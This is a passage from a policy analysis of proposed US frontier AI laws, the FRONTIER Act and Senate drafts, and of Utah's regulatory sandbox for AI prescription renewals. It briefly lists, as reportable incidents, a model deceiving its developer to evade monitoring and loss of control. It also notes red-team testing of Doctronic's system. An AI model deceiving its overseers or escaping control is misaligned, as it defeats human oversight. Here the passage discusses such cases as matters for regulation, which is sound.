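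States would have kept a role in enforcement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared the plan to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general could opt in to receive confidential safety reports and could sue alongside the federal government. The federal government would then not be "a single point of failure" if it lost interest.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Tech Times reported that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The Washington Examiner found critics in the industry, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Because the critics wanted opposite changes, the sponsors couldn't satisfy them all by adding duties or widening the override.

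### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and duties

Seven weeks later the same two sponsors introduced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It groups companies by size, and each group must meet every obligation that applies to smaller companies.

Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Serious incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

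A "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire an outside verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the verifier must report at least every six months.

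| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size that triggers a safety framework | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside checks | None | None | Yearly audit, plus reviews every six months for the largest |
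| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to halt a model | No | No | Yes |

The IVO reviews are the biggest advance on state law. An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company follows its own plan, but an IVO would judge whether the plan is good enough. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings before the government saw them.

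The standard the IVO would apply is weaker than it sounds. A developer would pass if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion. A popular model's benefits could easily exceed that, so its developer could pass without doing anything about the risk.

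A developer must also respond to an IVO's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill sets no fine for failing to carry them out. Unless the new Under Secretary's rules add one, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order.

The bill gives IVOs the protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball wanted for developers. People harmed by a catastrophe couldn't sue a licensed IVO over a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Developers get no such immunity, so revoking an IVO's license would do less damage than revoking the license of one of Ball's private regulators. The developers that IVO had assessed would only have to hire a different one.

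The $50 million revenue test would exempt some risky companies from the framework and audit requirements. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would owe neither, even if its model were more dangerous than its rivals' products. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but never lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, but those advances let companies build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the 10^26 threshold.

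### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover training and internal use as well as public release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

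Developers would also gain a second privilege, because these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. But this privilege probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, because the government excluded the company over contract terms, not an imminent catastrophe.

The time limits and written findings address some of the problems with the FCC's public interest standard, but provisional orders could still escape court review. A developer can ask for a hearing, before an officer whom the Secretary may choose. No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so an order that lapsed after 45 days might never reach a judge. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional, but this might not cover a claim that the Secretary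 retaliated against a developer's speech, as ABC accused the FCC of doing. A hostile Secretary could then keep a model off the market for six weeks, a long time in an industry that replaces its models within months. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would solve this problem.

### What the July bill would override

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars state and local governments from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States would keep laws that don't target AI developers, so a hospital could still sue for negligence. They could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. AB 2013, which requires training data summaries,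 would probably survive because those summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause itself is less clear, because "new" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones or only duties that states create after the bill becomes law. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive, and developers would take on federal duties without getting the relief offered in return. Congress should settle which meaning applies before it votes.

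The override's timing also favors developers. It has no end date, whereas the June draft's freeze would have expired after three years. It starts earlier than most of the duties, because Section 9 has no delay. The framework and the first audit come due a year after enactment, and the first IVO review at least a year after the government licenses an IVO. As a result, for about a year there might be no law requiring developers to follow the frameworks they have published under SB 53.

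The override also covers companies with few federal duties. A developer with less than $50 million in revenue would not have to produce a federal framework or undergo a federal audit, and no state could require either. The clause overrides state incident-reporting rules for AI models of any size, so even a company far below 10^26 operations would have no state or federal incident-reporting duties.

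A developer that broke the federal rules would pay a fine but keep its protection from state law. State attorneys general could sue for the fines, but a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold, and a weak federal settlement could end the matter. A better clause would protect a developer from SB 53 only while its federal audits were up to date and its IVO was satisfied. The state law would then apply again to any company that fell short.

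*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also warns that courts might strike down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps as compelled speech, but leave the override in place. Developers would then be bound by neither the federal duties nor the overridden state laws. The commentary calls this "a bold bet". Congress could avoid the risk by adding a sentence that ends the override if a court blocks the duties.

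### A floor instead of a ceiling

The bill may still change. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Congress could, for example, turn the July bill's ceiling on state rules into a federal minimum, which would let states keep or pass stricter rules on catastrophic risk.

In the earlier example, the ceiling was worth $65 million a year to the developer, including $60 million from protection against a stricter future state law. A floor would not give that protection. The developer might still save the $5 million it spends on similar paperwork, but it would owe the same $40 million in federal duties. Instead of gaining $25 million a year, it would lose at least $35 million, so it should oppose a bill that it would have supported with a ceiling.

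If it became law, a federal floor would serve the public better than overriding state laws, because the public would get the audits and states could still set stricter rules. But a floor would remove most of the reason for developers to support the bill, and probably for many Republicans to vote for it. The bill would then be close to a plain mandate, and its chances would depend on whether Congress was willing to pass one.

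A federal floor can still cut duplicate work. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognize federal rules that are at least as strict, so that a developer can satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following the federal one. If every state did this, developers would have much less reason to complain about fifty sets of forms. They would still risk a much stricter state law, which is what they most want to avoid.

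### The Senate's versions

Senators are discussing a bill that would place broader duties on AI developers and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. At the time, the senators had published no text and were still negotiating how much power the government should have.

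They also disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while the FRONTIER Act relies mostly on private IVOs. Government testers wouldn't depend on developers for their income, but they would answer to officials who might want to punish or protect a company. Private testers chosen by the developer would face less pressure from officials but would depend on the developer for income. It would be reasonable to use both, with government staff repeating a sample of the private tests.

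A power to block releases might go further than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because the government could block a model it judged unsafe without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. A duty of care is much vaguer than a duty to publish a framework or undergo an audit. Nobody could say in advance how much testing would be enough, so developers would depend on whoever interpreted the duty, as broadcasters depend on the FCC. Adding a list of required tests would reduce that uncertainty.

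Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who led the 2025 vote against the ten-year ban, has her own draft. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes regular risk assessments and a duty of care that covers foreseeable harm to users. The bill would therefore cover everyday injuries, such as a chatbot's harm to a teenager, which the FRONTIER Act leaves to the states. Its full title includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so Blackburn evidently objects less to preemption itself than to granting it without getting anything in return.

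### One standard or many

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that developers need one set of rules. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, praised the act's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different state ones. The best evidence for this view is the number of AI bills in state legislatures, because the laws on frontier developers that states have already passed closely resemble each other. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological and nuclear weapons, and it can test models against classified information.

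Some safety advocates accepted the trade after the sponsors narrowed it. In endorsements reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill's narrower preemption and strong audit provisions but still wanted changes.

Others objected to giving up state power at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the override and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, but the July bill dropped those protections. SB 53's protection for employees would probably survive, because Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their staff. However, that protection helps only people whom California law covers.

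The bill's history supports the states. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as SB 53 does, by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and its audit report covers much the same ground as the one in SB 315. Congress could copy these rules only because states had tried them first. A permanent ceiling would stop states from developing the next version, and Congress is slow to update the rules it sets. It left the piano-roll royalty at two cents for almost seventy years. If Congress wants a ceiling, the June draft's expiry date and the July bill's narrower scope would work better together than either would alone.

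Some people want binding duties on developers with nothing given in return, and Illinois imposed such duties when it passed SB 315. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took an intermediate position in the *New York Times* in June 2025. He opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would have left the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal requirement that developers publish how they test their models, and accepted that such a standard could later replace state laws.

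Overriding state AI laws loses votes in Congress as well as winning them. Preemption turned House Democrats and some conservatives against the June draft, and 99 senators voted to remove the 2025 version. The usual argument for offering it is that Congress can't pass a mandate unless developers get something in return. That may be true of the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, but lawmakers who offer preemption may be giving up a lot for support that still falls short of a majority.

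### Where Congress stands

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. It was still there in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, were then leading a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

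In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but expected no quick result. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

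Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

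## Utah's waivers for supervised AI pilots

A state can relax its own rules without Congress. Since 2024 Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time in return for safeguards and data. Such programs are often called regulatory sandboxes. Waivers can be very valuable in medicine because the law lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, so an AI company needs one before its software can lawfully prescribe.

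### How a waiver works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a waiver only if the agency regulating the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The office also can't waive federal law. The FDA could still object to software that prescribes, but it has signaled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

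A company applies with a plan for using its product safely. The office consults specialists, negotiates changes and makes the final plan part of a contract. The National Law Review lists two early agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a New York startup whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for practicing without a license. It also promises not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal, as long as that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. In return, Doctronic must follow its safety plan, tell users that they are dealing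 with an AI, and give them a way to complain to the state.

Each month the company must report how many renewals its AI approved and refused, and how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end.

The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic can request one extension of up to 12 more. The term began when the parties signed in October 2025, more than two months before the state announced the program. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still running in mid-November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. The term is short because the office is supposed to report what it learns to the legislature, which can then change the law for everyone or leave it alone.

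If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement ends and the division can enforce the law as usual. Either side can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

That threat is more believable than the FCC's power to take away a broadcast license, because Doctronic would lose only its renewal business and could keep selling video visits with doctors. But the power to cancel "for any reason" could also let officials punish a company for its politics. Requiring the office to give a written safety reason would put very little burden on the state.

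The waiver does not restrict private lawsuits, unlike the liability shields that lawmakers proposed in California and Illinois, but patients may still find it hard to sue. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship. The state also excused the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, who might need it as evidence if injured.

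### From renewals to new prescriptions

To renew a prescription, a Utah resident proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. The AI then asks whether the drug is working, what else the patient takes, and whether anything has changed, including side effects and allergies. It can approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal and send it to a pharmacy, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't change a dose or start a new drug. The pharmacist knows that an AI approved the renewal and can ask a doctor to review it.

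The list of about 190 drugs covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that it also excludes injectables and ADHD drugs. It does include some drugs that need careful use, such as blood thinners and a treatment for irregular heartbeat.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. The company treats only acne, and only with a short list of creams and other products applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians' oversight loosens in three stages, as it does for Doctronic.

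| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
| Doctor approves before the order goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Price to the patient | $4 a renewal | From $4.99 a month |
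| Length | 12 months from signing | 12 months from launch |

Utah has apparently applied Doctronic's first stage more strictly than the contract requires. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the company had to reach 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, not 250 in total.

The staging gives a company a strong reason to meet its obligations. While doctors check every renewal, the waiver saves Doctronic almost nothing, and it becomes valuable only once they check one in ten or fewer. As with the six extra months of exclusivity for testing drugs in children, most of the reward comes after the work. The test for moving to the next stage is weak because Doctronic's contract lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score.

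Nolla's contract corrects two faults in the earlier one. Its 12-month period begins only when patients can use the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and requires it to show the office those terms before launch. A company could still argue that an arbitration clause changes only where a patient brings a claim, so the next contract should mention arbitration explicitly.

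### What the state has found so far

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months of renewals. The company's analysis rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at worst in cases where doctors had disagreed with the AI. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

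In October, the radio station KUER published more detailed figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from data Doctronic reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic relays the main numbers. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If only completed renewals count toward the 250, at most two of the nine drug classes could have left the first stage by then.

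An AI that hands most requests to someone else may be suitably cautious, but it saves doctors less time, and saving their time was a main reason for the waiver.

Doctronic says its AI agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and caused no adverse events. But if doctors would refuse only 3 percent of requests, a program that approved everything would also score 97 percent. The more important figure is how often the AI approved a renewal that a doctor would have refused. Utah should be able to calculate this from its monthly reports, because they separate approvals from refusals, and it should publish the result.

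Doctronic's own doctors review its cases, and the state has only recently brought in ten volunteer clinicians to look at them. Utah added outside evaluators in October along with its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### The medical board's objection

The state's medical licensing board learned about the Doctronic pilot after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and other drugs, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

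The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals but noted that its role was advisory.

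This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since no patient was relying on the AI alone, but it did not adequately address the complaint about consultation. Doctronic had promised in its plan to share its results with the medical board, so somebody should have told the board about the pilot. The current stage also does not show whether the later ones will be safe. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that under staged designs like this, human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

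The strongest medical criticism is that the AI may not be able to read patients' test results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. The AI asks patients about their tests, but the critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public materials to show that it can see the records themselves. According to the critique, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May the state examined whether to require access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against ordinary practice, in which doctors often renew prescriptions with incomplete information. That comparison is reasonable for an allergy pill, but for drugs that need blood tests, the state could require a recent result or take the drug off the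 list.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs low risk but worries about how fast such programs grow, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Within a year of the Doctronic agreement, Utah had also approved AI renewals of some psychiatric drugs and Nolla's first prescriptions.

### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Texas opened its own sandbox in January 2026. Its Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish the company for breaking waived rules. The state can't waive its bans on certain harmful uses, such as AI designed to encourage self-harm. Companies report every quarter, and the department reports to the legislature every year. At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September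 2025, which would allow waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Companies would apply through the White House science office, and each waiver would last two years and be renewable. An agency that missed its deadline to respond would be treated as having no objection. Congress would get yearly reports. In all three programs, lawmakers get a government summary of the results, and none relies on companies publishing their full data. Utah's short term and signed consent are the better model, because ten years is long enough for a temporary exception to become the normal rule without a vote, and a busy agency's failure to respond is a poor reason to suspend a safety regulation.

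### Why the design suits narrow uses

Renewals are a good subject for staged oversight because the AI does the same small task again and again, a doctor can judge each result, and most mistakes affect one patient who can be switched back. Reviewers can therefore count errors. If a share p of decisions contains an error that the reviewer would recognize, the chance of finding at least one in n reviewed cases is:

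1 − (1 − p)^n

| How often the AI makes the error | Found in 100 cases | Found in 250 cases | Found in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Doctronic's first stage would almost certainly reveal a common error but would probably miss one that affects one patient in a thousand. That is tolerable for most of these drugs, since later samples may find the error and the harm is usually limited. Nolla's 100 cases are a weaker test, though a wrong acne cream does less damage than a wrong heart drug. The calculation assumes that the doctor can recognize the error, but a doctor who sees only what the AI collected will miss an abnormal blood test that the AI failed to collect.

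The worst harms from a general-purpose model occur in far fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon once in 50 million conversations, and people have 100 million conversations with it a day. It would give such help about twice a day, but a review of 1,250 conversations would have only a 0.0025 percent chance of including a case. Reviewing conversations afterward also couldn't take back help the person had already received.

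Utah could accept that testers had found ways to trick Doctronic's AI, because ordinary patients don't try to trick it. With a general-purpose model, the few people who do try are the main danger, so a clean record with ordinary users is weak evidence that the model is safe. Finding the failures attackers could exploit takes experts who deliberately attack the model before its release, as they would under the safety tests in the federal and state proposals.

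A state also has much less to offer the developer of such a model. Utah could bargain with Doctronic because prescribing requires a license, but a state has nothing comparable to waive for a chatbot, which can be released without one. The design fits better when a general-purpose model is used for a regulated job, such as giving legal advice. Regulators could then count its mistakes in that job, but the developer would still need separate tests for everything else the model can do.
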